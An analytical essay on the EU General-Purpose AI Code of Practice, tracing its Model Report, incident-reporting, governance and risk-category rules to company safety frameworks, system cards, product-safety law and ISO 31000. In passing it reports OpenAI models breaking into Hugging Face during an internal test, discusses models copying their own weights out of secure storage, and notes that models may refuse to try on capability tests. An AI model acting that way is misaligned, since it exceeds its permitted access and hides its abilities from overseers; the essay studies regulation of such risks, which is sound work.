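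Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it left for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model. The signatory must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence:

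- how the signatory identified the risks, how each could lead to harm, and how probable and severe the harm would be;
- how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of a model whose full abilities testers have brought out;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods, the scoring and any human scores for comparison;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
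- the safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures;
- in outline, how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans.

The samples matter because a score alone doesn't show why a model failed a task. Failure is reassuring if the model lacked the ability, but not if it refused to try or lost its tools to a software fault. Random selection stops the signatory from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a less common fault. They would include at least one spoiled run 97% of the time if a fault spoiled half of the runs, but only 41% of the time if it spoiled one in ten. The AI Office can therefore ask for more samples, and the signatory must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

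Outside evaluations are one input to the report. Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain its choice of evaluators. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the signatory must show either that the model is no riskier than an earlier one or that it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. After a failed search, the signatory must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

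Measure 7.5 calls for information about developments that could change the wider picture of risk, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

### When the AI Office receives it

The signatory must write the report before it places the model on the market, but can deliver it on the day of release. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory sends an interim version that need only contain its reasons for proceeding and the information on wider changes. The AI Office could have a company's conclusions without the test results behind them for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model.

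At the current pace of releases, a developer's next model can come out three weeks after the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. If Anthropic had used the full three-week delay, the complete Model Report would have been due on 22 September, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5.

A signatory must update its report when it has good reason to think that the justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or when better tests become available. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same or a more capable model will follow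 within a month. A company that replaces its best model every two months will seldom reach this deadline, so the rule matters more for slower companies and for those that keep adding tools to an old model.

"Similarly safe or safer" models are also exempt from the six-monthly update. To qualify for a given risk, a model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, ignoring small gains that don't materially raise that risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The reference model normally needs a full assessment and its own Model Report, but a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without either if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

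### How much comes from system cards?

System cards are the most visible precedent. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described the model's dangers, tests by more than 50 outside experts, and the safeguards OpenAI had added and their limits. Measures 7.1 and 7.3 of the Code require much the same material. However, the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their tests and results in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The Code's drafters would therefore probably have asked for test results even if system cards had not existed.

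The section on intended behaviour has a clearer source in industry. Measure 7.1 notes that a description of intended behaviour is "often known as a 'model specification'". OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, five months before work on the Code began. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes the measure as formalising what developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

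GovAI also argues that the specification has a new purpose in the Code, to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate. On this reading, it must cover all intended behaviour that matters significantly for systemic risk, such as limits on how far the model may act on its own. That seems right, since the specification is part of a report on risk. A company could then link to its public document only if that document covered all of this behaviour.

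Recent cards resemble the Model Report even more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on threat modelling and internal model use, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But OpenAI wrote both cards after signing the Code, so the Code may have influenced the cards.

### Internal reports and safety cases

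Measure 7.2 requires an argument that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. A system card can report worrying results and safeguards without including such an argument. The closest precedent in company policy is a pair of internal documents that Anthropic introduced in its October 2024 policy. In a capability report, staff would argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. In a safeguards report, they would show that the protections were adequate for a model that might have reached such a threshold. Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision.

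The Code's first draft appeared a month later. The AI Office was to receive the same report that the company used internally, so the drafters clearly had an internal decision document in mind. They may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but nobody involved has confirmed this, and a month left little time to do so. OpenAI added documents with almost the same names to its policy in April 2025, after the third draft, too late to be a source.

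The safety case may have influenced both Anthropic's reports and the Code's. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. They break the main claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and state the assumptions the argument depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form, with eight numbered claims about misalignment, some divided into narrower ones.

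Measure 7.2 has two features of a safety case. It calls for a positive argument that the risk is acceptable, so a company can't just report that its tests found nothing alarming. It also calls for the conditions under which that argument would fail, which Measure 7.6 makes grounds for updating the report. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because only vetted customers can use its hacking abilities. If the company later opens those abilities to everyone, the argument no longer holds and the company needs to update the report.

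But Commitment 7 doesn't prescribe the structure of a safety case, and a long essay with no numbered claims could satisfy it. The regulator also has a weaker role under the Code. In Britain, the operator of an offshore platform can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas a signatory of the Code can release a model before anyone has accepted its Model Report.

### Checking a system card against the Code

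Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 is about 210 pages long and covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic tested the model against the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the EU Code and California's law.

| Measure | Examples of what the card supplies | What the AI Office should receive |
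|---|---|---|
| 7.2: why the risk is acceptable | Safeguards for known biological weapons, and a conclusion that catastrophic risk is "low, but still not negligible" | A detailed justification covering all of the model's systemic risks |
| 7.2: safety margin | A wider margin for cyber misuse, which means blocking some harmless requests | Details of the margins in the whole assessment |
| 7.2: when the reasons would fail | Two reasons why automated AI research is not yet a concern: AI has not doubled the pace of progress, and the model can't replace senior researchers | An explicit list of foreseeable conditions |
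| 7.2: how the company decided | A statement that outside testers' input contributes to risk findings and launch decisions | Whether and how that input informed this decision |
| 7.3: test results | A score of 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221 | All relevant results, with methods and scoring |
| 7.3: samples | Summaries of what testers saw | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request |
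| 7.3: next six months | Plans to improve the cyber filters and retire one biology test | An outline of planned development, expected abilities and new safeguards |

The card meets much of Measure 7.3, which covers test results. It includes scoring rubrics, human comparisons and results that don't favour Anthropic's conclusions. For example, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, because it had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only specialists would catch. But Anthropic also reports an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.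 The exercise is only indirect evidence about weapons, but a Model Report should explain how the company weighed it.

For known weapons, Anthropic treats the model as dangerous without settling whether it has crossed the threshold. It says it may spend less time on this question when the matching safeguards are already in place. That is a reasonable way to decide on a release, but it can leave readers knowing less about what would happen if the safeguards failed. Measure 7.3 requires comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the model at its full abilities, so the AI Office should receive an assessment that doesn't assume the safeguards work.

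Harmful manipulation is a harder case. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range of Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the risk is acceptable. Every signatory must assess manipulation as one of four required risks, so a Model Report would need another argument, such as evidence that the safeguards work or a wide safety margin.

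The samples would be the clearest addition. A company can publish a model's score on a test about acquiring a virus, but it shouldn't publish random answers from a model that scored 0.87. The AI Office needs such answers to judge whether the company has interpreted the score correctly.

### A regulator in place of the public

A system card has many kinds of readers, including customers, rivals and potential attackers. Anthropic's card devotes about 40 pages to general abilities such as coding and office work, which a Model Report can cover in a high-level description. A public card also has to leave out anything that would help someone build a weapon or get round a filter. A Model Report goes to the AI Office without redactions, and EU confidentiality rules protect it.

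The one exception is that a signatory can redact whatever national security laws require it to withhold. An American company might therefore have to withhold the results of classified tests of its model for nuclear risks from the EU, even though nuclear weapons are among the risks it must report on.

The yearly reports under the Digital Services Act are a precedent for giving the regulator a full version and the public an edited one. They are not a precedent for much else in Commitment 7, because they cover services already in operation and don't have to justify a release. The idea of informing a government before release had already appeared in the British guide of 2023.

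The Code also requires much less publication than the Digital Services Act, where publication is the general rule. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Similarly safe or safer models need no published summary.

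Reporting to the AI Office instead of the public has drawbacks as well as benefits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated publicly that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. Outsiders can doubt that the protections are strong enough but, unlike the AI Office, can't demand the evidence. Still, outsiders sometimes notice what officials miss. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in a heading that readers were being "gaslit" about automated research. Nobody outside the AI Office can challenge a confidential report in this way.

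A detailed system card would probably satisfy Measure 10.2, so it may serve as the public summary of a Model Report. But the Code doesn't require that much detail. Under the Code alone, a signatory could replace a 210-page system card with a summary of a few pages.

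## Which parts of the EU code come from neither source?

Much of the Code would be familiar to a medical device seller or bank auditor who had never seen a responsible scaling policy. Terms such as "placing on the market", "serious incident" and "recall" come from EU product-safety law. The order in which signatories assess risks and the way they divide responsibility for them come from general risk management. AI developers had drawn on some of the same traditions.

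### Selling, withdrawing and recalling a model

CSIS describes the AI Act as "a product safety type of legislation". In EU laws of this type, such as those on toys and medical devices, legislators set general requirements and European standards bodies write the technical detail. The manufacturer must make sure a product is safe before first supplying it in the EU (legally, "placing it on the market"). If the product later turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer must withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers.

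CSIS describes the Code as a stand-in that it expected to last only until proper standards were ready. It explains that the duties on general-purpose models were due to apply a year after the Act entered into force, which was too soon for the standards bodies, and that the field had few settled practices for them to write down.

The Code ties its main deadlines to the day a signatory places a model on the market. This works less well for AI models than for ordinary products, because a model can cause harm before it is released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 supports this warning, since it exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential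 to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its chatbot might find it hard to argue that it qualifies for this exemption.

Company frameworks had dealt with this problem by restricting development as well as release, and Measure 4.2 of the Code does the same. If a model's systemic risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. Article 93 of the Act lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures the Commission can demand. The limit on development resembles the companies' promises, and the remedies after release come from product law.

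Withdrawal is easier for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for most products, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. But recall is close to meaningless once anyone can download a model's weights, since nobody can retrieve the copies.

### Monitoring after release

Recital 114 gives "post-market monitoring" as an example of how providers should keep assessing systemic risks, though Article 55 doesn't mention monitoring a model once it is on the market. Manufacturers of medical devices have a similar duty. Measure 3.5 of the Code makes post-market monitoring a commitment that lasts until the signatory retires the model from the market. The signatory gathers information on whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating. It might collect user complaints, pay people who find flaws, search known malware for signs that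 criminals are using the model, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy.

Another of the measure's requirements is harder to trace to product law. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

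This part seems to come from research on auditing AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proposal for a legal right to publish critical findings and a 2024 proposal to protect good-faith evaluators from legal threats and account suspensions. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's rules on risk assessment, so at least one of the drafters knows this literature well. The Digital Services Act's data access for vetted researchers is another possible precedent. The elements METR found in company frameworks include outside oversight, but only as a general intention.

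### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets four deadlines, three of which match older rules for incidents involving high-risk AI systems (Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024) and medical devices (the EU's 2017 regulation).

| Type of harm | Code | Article 73 | Medical devices |
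|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, for most other serious incidents |

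The Code's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days probably came from the medical devices regulation by way of Article 73. The exception is the five-day deadline, which covers cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Medical devices don't pose this danger, but Anthropic's 2023 policy had already addressed it.

The time allowed for reporting starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. It must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's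 *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Product law has left a gap in how serious incidents are defined for models. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces a definition of a serious incident as a fault in an AI *system* that leads to one of the harms in the first, third or fourth row of the table. But Article 55 is about *models*, which are components of systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to Article 73, so it doesn't settle how the definition works for models.

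OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office as well as to the public, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. If a model broke into a company's servers during a test and copied private files, but nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, the developer could argue about whether this was "serious harm to property" or a breach of rights under the Act. A signatory of the Code would have much less room for argument, because the Code's list includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

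### The steps of risk assessment

The steps of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, line up closely with the Code's commitments.

| ISO 31000 | The Code |
|---|---|
| Set the scope, context and criteria | EU Framework and acceptance criteria (commitments 1 and 4) |
| Identify risks | Commitment 2 |
| Analyse them | Commitment 3 |
| Evaluate them against the criteria | Commitment 4 |
| Treat them | Commitments 5 and 6 |
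| Monitor and review | Measure 3.5, and a yearly review of the EU Framework |
| Record and report | Commitments 7 and 10 |

The order of the steps alone proves little, because nobody can analyse a risk before finding it. The wording is better evidence. ISO 31000 defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". The two definitions of a "risk source" are almost as close. The second draft also stated the aim of following existing standards in these steps, and the final text does follow them.

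The Code departs from ISO 31000 in how it defines and treats risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include good effects, and it allows a company to deal with a risk by insuring against it. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and calls for reducing a risk and reassessing it until it is acceptable. The AI Act and the Code take this safety approach, so a signatory can't satisfy Commitment 4 by buying insurance against the cyberattacks its model might enable.

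Measure 3.4 of the Code requires an estimate of how probable and how severe each systemic risk is, which the first company policies did not provide. Signatories can express it as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, which are familiar formats in risk management. One of the Code's examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another multiplies a percentage range by a range of damage in euros. But the Code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", which would add little to the scales OpenAI was already using in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues note a lack of guidance on presenting such estimates and of historical data for risks such as loss of control.

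For the work of tracing how a model could cause harm, the code uses the risk management term "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling", which is common among developers. According to the glossary, this is because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### What companies had already borrowed

OpenAI's 2023 policy scored each model before and after safeguards, and Measure 7.3 of the Code requires a similar comparison in the Model Report. The Code's drafters could have taken this idea from a textbook rather than from OpenAI, since risk managers also distinguish "inherent" from "residual" risk. OpenAI's scale from low to critical is just as common in risk management. The same uncertainty applies to what Anthropic borrowed from biosafety and, probably, from safety cases.

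It is harder to say how much companies took from ISO standards in particular. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares company frameworks with international standards and reports both convergence and divergence. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, the comparison treats them as two approaches that developed in parallel. If they did, some of the overlap may come from people arriving at the same sensible steps independently.

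The standards probably did not reach the Code only through the companies, because the Code would then have the same gaps as company practice. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which appeared between the Code's second and third drafts, found that companies' approaches often lacked the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. The Code fills several of these gaps with standard tools, including probability estimates and internal audit. Its drafters must have consulted the standards themselves, or people who knew them.

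### Who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 has the clearest source outside AI, the "three lines of defence" model used in many industries. The Institute of Internal Auditors has set out this model in several papers. In a bank, the managers who make loans are responsible for the risks those loans create. A risk department that earns nothing from lending supports and challenges them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, which oversees everyone.

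Measure 8.1 of the Code creates the same four roles under slightly different names:

- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks them, and can't also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone similar, checks whether the whole process is adequate.
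- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises the process.

A signatory that adopts this arrangement, adjusted to suit its risks, is presumed to fulfil the measure. It can also divide the responsibilities differently, and smaller companies have simpler options.

Suppose a head of research wants to release a model after a test of its ability to help with biological weapons gave ambiguous results. Under this arrangement, a risk officer whose job doesn't depend on the release would be responsible for the risk assessment, and an auditor could later check whether the company had followed its EU Framework. But the measure doesn't let the risk officer veto the release. If the chief executive sides with the head of research, the risk officer can object, but the board committee might not step in.

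Auditing's influence on the Code is well documented. The Code's drafters cited the institute's model in their second draft. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied that model to AI companies nine months before Anthropic published its first policy. Alaga and colleagues cite two of the institute's papers, and Markus Anderljung worked on both their rubric and the Code's governance rules.

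Company frameworks had parts of this structure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both checked other people's decisions, much as a risk department does. The compliance function under the Digital Services Act does the same. But the 2023 policies gave internal auditors no comparable role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later graded companies on criteria that included a risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee.

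The rest of Commitment 8 also follows general practice, with one exception. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is the addition, and safety teams need it to run their tests. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that nobody suffers for reporting a risk to the authorities.

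On 28 October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. (DG CNECT is the department that includes the AI Office.) The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist. It also describes how all three measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. This officially acknowledges a source outside AI, but it came more than a year after the Code. The report is therefore better evidence of how the Commission now understands Commitment 8 than of what the Code's drafters consulted. Their own citation in the second draft is stronger evidence of that.

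### One source among several

Product-safety law and general risk management explain nearly all of commitments 8 and 9 and the basic sequence of commitments 2 to 6. They also explain smaller details. For example, Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep certain documents for ten years after placing a model on the market, which is the usual period in EU product law. Even the EU Framework may have come from them, since Recital 114 of the Act, which predates the drafting of the Code, gives "risk-management policies" as an example of what providers should have.

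Risk-management standards and product law explain much less of what happens within each step. ISO 31000 recommends that an organisation set criteria for its risks, but it gives no reason to base them on what a model can do. Product law generally assumes that a manufacturer knows what its product does. A Code based on these sources alone would have included a procedure, some deadlines and an auditor, but probably no capability tiers, no tests to bring out abilities that a model's refusals conceal, and no rule that security should increase with capability. The company policies of 2023 and 2024 would have supplied those three things, but not probability estimates, incident deadlines or internal audit.

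Company frameworks can therefore fairly be called the "second ancestor" in the sense that they supplied most of the Code's distinctive content about AI, but they and platform law do not account for the whole text. Product-safety law and risk standards are more likely sources of the Code's everyday procedures than the Digital Services Act, whose clearest contributions are in the AI Act itself.

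## Do risk categories built for catastrophes fit duties about rights and society?

The final Code contains two very different lists of risks. Appendix 1.1 (Samwald et al.) sets out five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.4 names four specific risks that a signatory must assess for every model. Three of them (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and cyber offence) are the kind of catastrophe that developers wrote their own policies about. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is partly a danger to democracy, so it also overlaps with the broader risks in Appendix 1.1.

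### Where the two lists came from

The five types come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which lists them in the same order. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that signatories must draw on. Of these, major accidents, democratic processes and false content also appear in recital 110 of the Act. Free expression and mental health are closer to the risks in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. Non-human welfare and the concentration of power appear in neither recital 110 nor Article 34.

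Recital 110 contains nearly all of the four named risks, although they look as if they came from company frameworks. After giving examples of harm to society, the recital lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and problems of control when a model departs from human intent. The wording largely follows the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023. The Code's drafters could therefore have found these risks without consulting company frameworks.

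However, the same passage of the recital also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The Code's manipulation category partly covers disinformation, but discrimination and privacy appear only as examples in Appendix 1.1. The drafters could have taken their four risks from the recital, but that does not explain why they left the others off the list.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* partly explains how the drafters selected risks. Their considerations included whether a provider could meaningfully assess the risk at the level of the model, and whether there was "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess parts of the risk. Companies were already testing models for weapons and hacking skills, which favored those risks on both counts. But discrimination was still on the list in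 that draft, so these considerations can't fully explain its later removal.

### From six risks to four

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks to rights and society |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more |
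| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, except that automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Listed "for potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must put them through a set process and decide which are systemic |

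The important change came in March 2025, when the drafters explained in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious, but thought other laws and other parts of the AI Act would address them better. They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

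The chairs may also have wanted to keep compliance "as easy as possible" by building on the kind of safety framework that many companies already had. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups and individuals, attributes this aim to an explainer that the chairs published with the third draft. The explainer cited nine company frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter complains that only one of the nine tried to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.

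This is the most direct evidence so far that company frameworks shaped the Code. It comes from opponents of the draft, who had reason to pick the most damaging phrases, but they quote the chairs' own words and list the documents. It also suggests that the Code adopted a gap in the frameworks along with their method. Companies had designed the frameworks for catastrophes and deliberately left most harms to rights for other teams to handle, so a drafter who started from them would have had tests and thresholds for biological weapons but very little for biased models.

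### Biological misuse and biased hiring under the same Code

Measure 2.1 of the final Code sets out two ways to identify systemic risks. The four named risks count as systemic automatically. To identify others, the signatory uses the five types to list risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, analyses the nature and sources of each, and then decides which are systemic.

Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential characteristics" to guide the analysis, all from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. It also lists six "contributing characteristics", such as whether the risk grows with the model's reach, develops quickly or is hard to reverse. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias, access to tools and the number of users.

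Suppose employers across the EU use hiring software that includes a new model. Early tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and that it ranks a CV lower when the applicant's name is common among an ethnic minority.

The company doesn't have to ask whether the biological risk is systemic. It must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and compare the result with its capability tiers. If the model reaches a tier defined by how much it helps novices, the EU Framework should already describe the safeguards this tier requires. The company can't release the model until it determines that the remaining risk is acceptable.

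The biased ranking has to pass an extra stage before the company must treat it as a systemic risk. Non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company should put it on the initial list. The same software serves thousands of employers, so it is easy to show a significant impact and spread across the value chain. But older and weaker models also rank CVs unfairly, so the company could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it. The company would have to explain in its Model Report how it identified risks, and the AI Office could question the decision. But it would not need to write scenarios, analyse the bias as a systemic risk or decide how much of it was acceptable.

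A more cautious company might reach the opposite conclusion. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights organisation CDT, cites research which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even while they understood the dialect better. Some bias may therefore grow with capability, but that is only a contributing characteristic and may not make the risk "specific" to the most capable models.

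This company would next need a way to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and capability tiers would not help much. Tiers work for biological risk because each increase in a model's ability makes a worse attack possible. Bias does not follow ability in the same way, since a model can become better at almost everything without treating applicants less fairly. The Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four it names, so the company could instead set a maximum difference in ranking between CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name.

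Even that criterion partly measures the wrong thing, because scale is a sensible test for catastrophes but an awkward one for rights that belong to individuals. An applicant who loses a job because of their name suffers the same wrong whether the average difference is large or small. CDT (2024) had made a related objection when the first draft limited its category to "large-scale" discrimination. The qualifier could lead companies to neglect discrimination against smaller minorities, although protecting minorities is the main purpose of the right.

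The Code also treats discrimination inconsistently. Under Commitment 9, a signatory whose model leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights has 15 days to report it. A company might therefore have to report discrimination that it had properly decided beforehand was not a systemic risk. It would have to take the incident into account the next time it identified risks, which is useful, but by then people would already have been harmed.

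### What happened to persuasion?

Manipulation is the named risk closest to the concerns of platform law, and the drafters narrowed it as they went along. The first draft covered large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". The third draft focused on models that distort a person's behaviour, particularly over several exchanges, and lead them to a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. It referred to the Commission's guidelines on the AI practices that the Act bans, so at least part of this definition came from EU law. The final version covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, and focuses on manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

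The narrower versions are easier to test. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot changes people's minds in a conversation, but no test of one model can show that it will reduce trust in the media. The evaluator also learns less from the narrower test. A model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor could still flood a social network with false stories because it is cheaper to run.

Persuasion has not been a stable category in OpenAI's policies. The company's Preparedness Framework tracked it in 2023, but by April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the tracked categories were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from the institute's list of research categories that OpenAI was still studying, such as long-range autonomy.

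OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which makes the omission less surprising. It would track a category only if, among other criteria, it could identify a causal path to harm of that kind. Manipulating an election could do lasting damage to a country without killing anyone, and nobody could reliably estimate the economic loss.

The final Code, published three months later, still named manipulation as a required risk. OpenAI then returned to the topic in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 public summary of its EU Framework. The summary defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI gives a table with three tiers for the other three named risks, but only a short paragraph for manipulation. That paragraph calls the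 company's approach "exploratory" and refers to "this risk tier" without describing one.

Measure 4.1 requires measurable capability tiers for manipulation, as it does for the other three named risks. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version that includes them. The statement that OpenAI currently estimates severity and probability for the other three risks is harder to explain, because it implies that OpenAI doesn't do so for manipulation. The Code requires an estimate for every identified systemic risk, though even a one-word judgement might have been enough.

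OpenAI argues that monitoring after release and other system-level measures may address many of these risks better than testing the model before release. This is a good argument for influence operations, because one message from a campaign can look like any other political opinion, and the evidence of manipulation may lie in the number of fake accounts and how they coordinate. Anthropic's simulated influence campaign had a similar weakness, since its targets weren't real people.

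OpenAI's preferred method is close to that of the Digital Services Act, which mostly involves examining a service people already use. The Code requires such monitoring, but it also requires a decision about the risk before release. Monitoring can't entirely replace that decision, because it starts only once people can use the model and is much harder when anyone can download the weights.

A year after the Code made manipulation a risk that signatories must assess, they and the Commission were still discussing how to assess it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the third meeting of their joint taskforce, which discussed how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed complementing pre-release tests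 with information about how people use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Did the Code empty the duty to protect rights?

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, who had negotiated the AI Act, protested against the third draft in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They told the Commission's vice-president for technology that it was "never the intention" to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether the extra duties apply to a model with the question of which risks its provider must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether the duties apply, but once they do, the provider must assess all of the model's systemic risks, including those to rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under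 which a platform's size triggers the duties but does not limit which harms it must examine.

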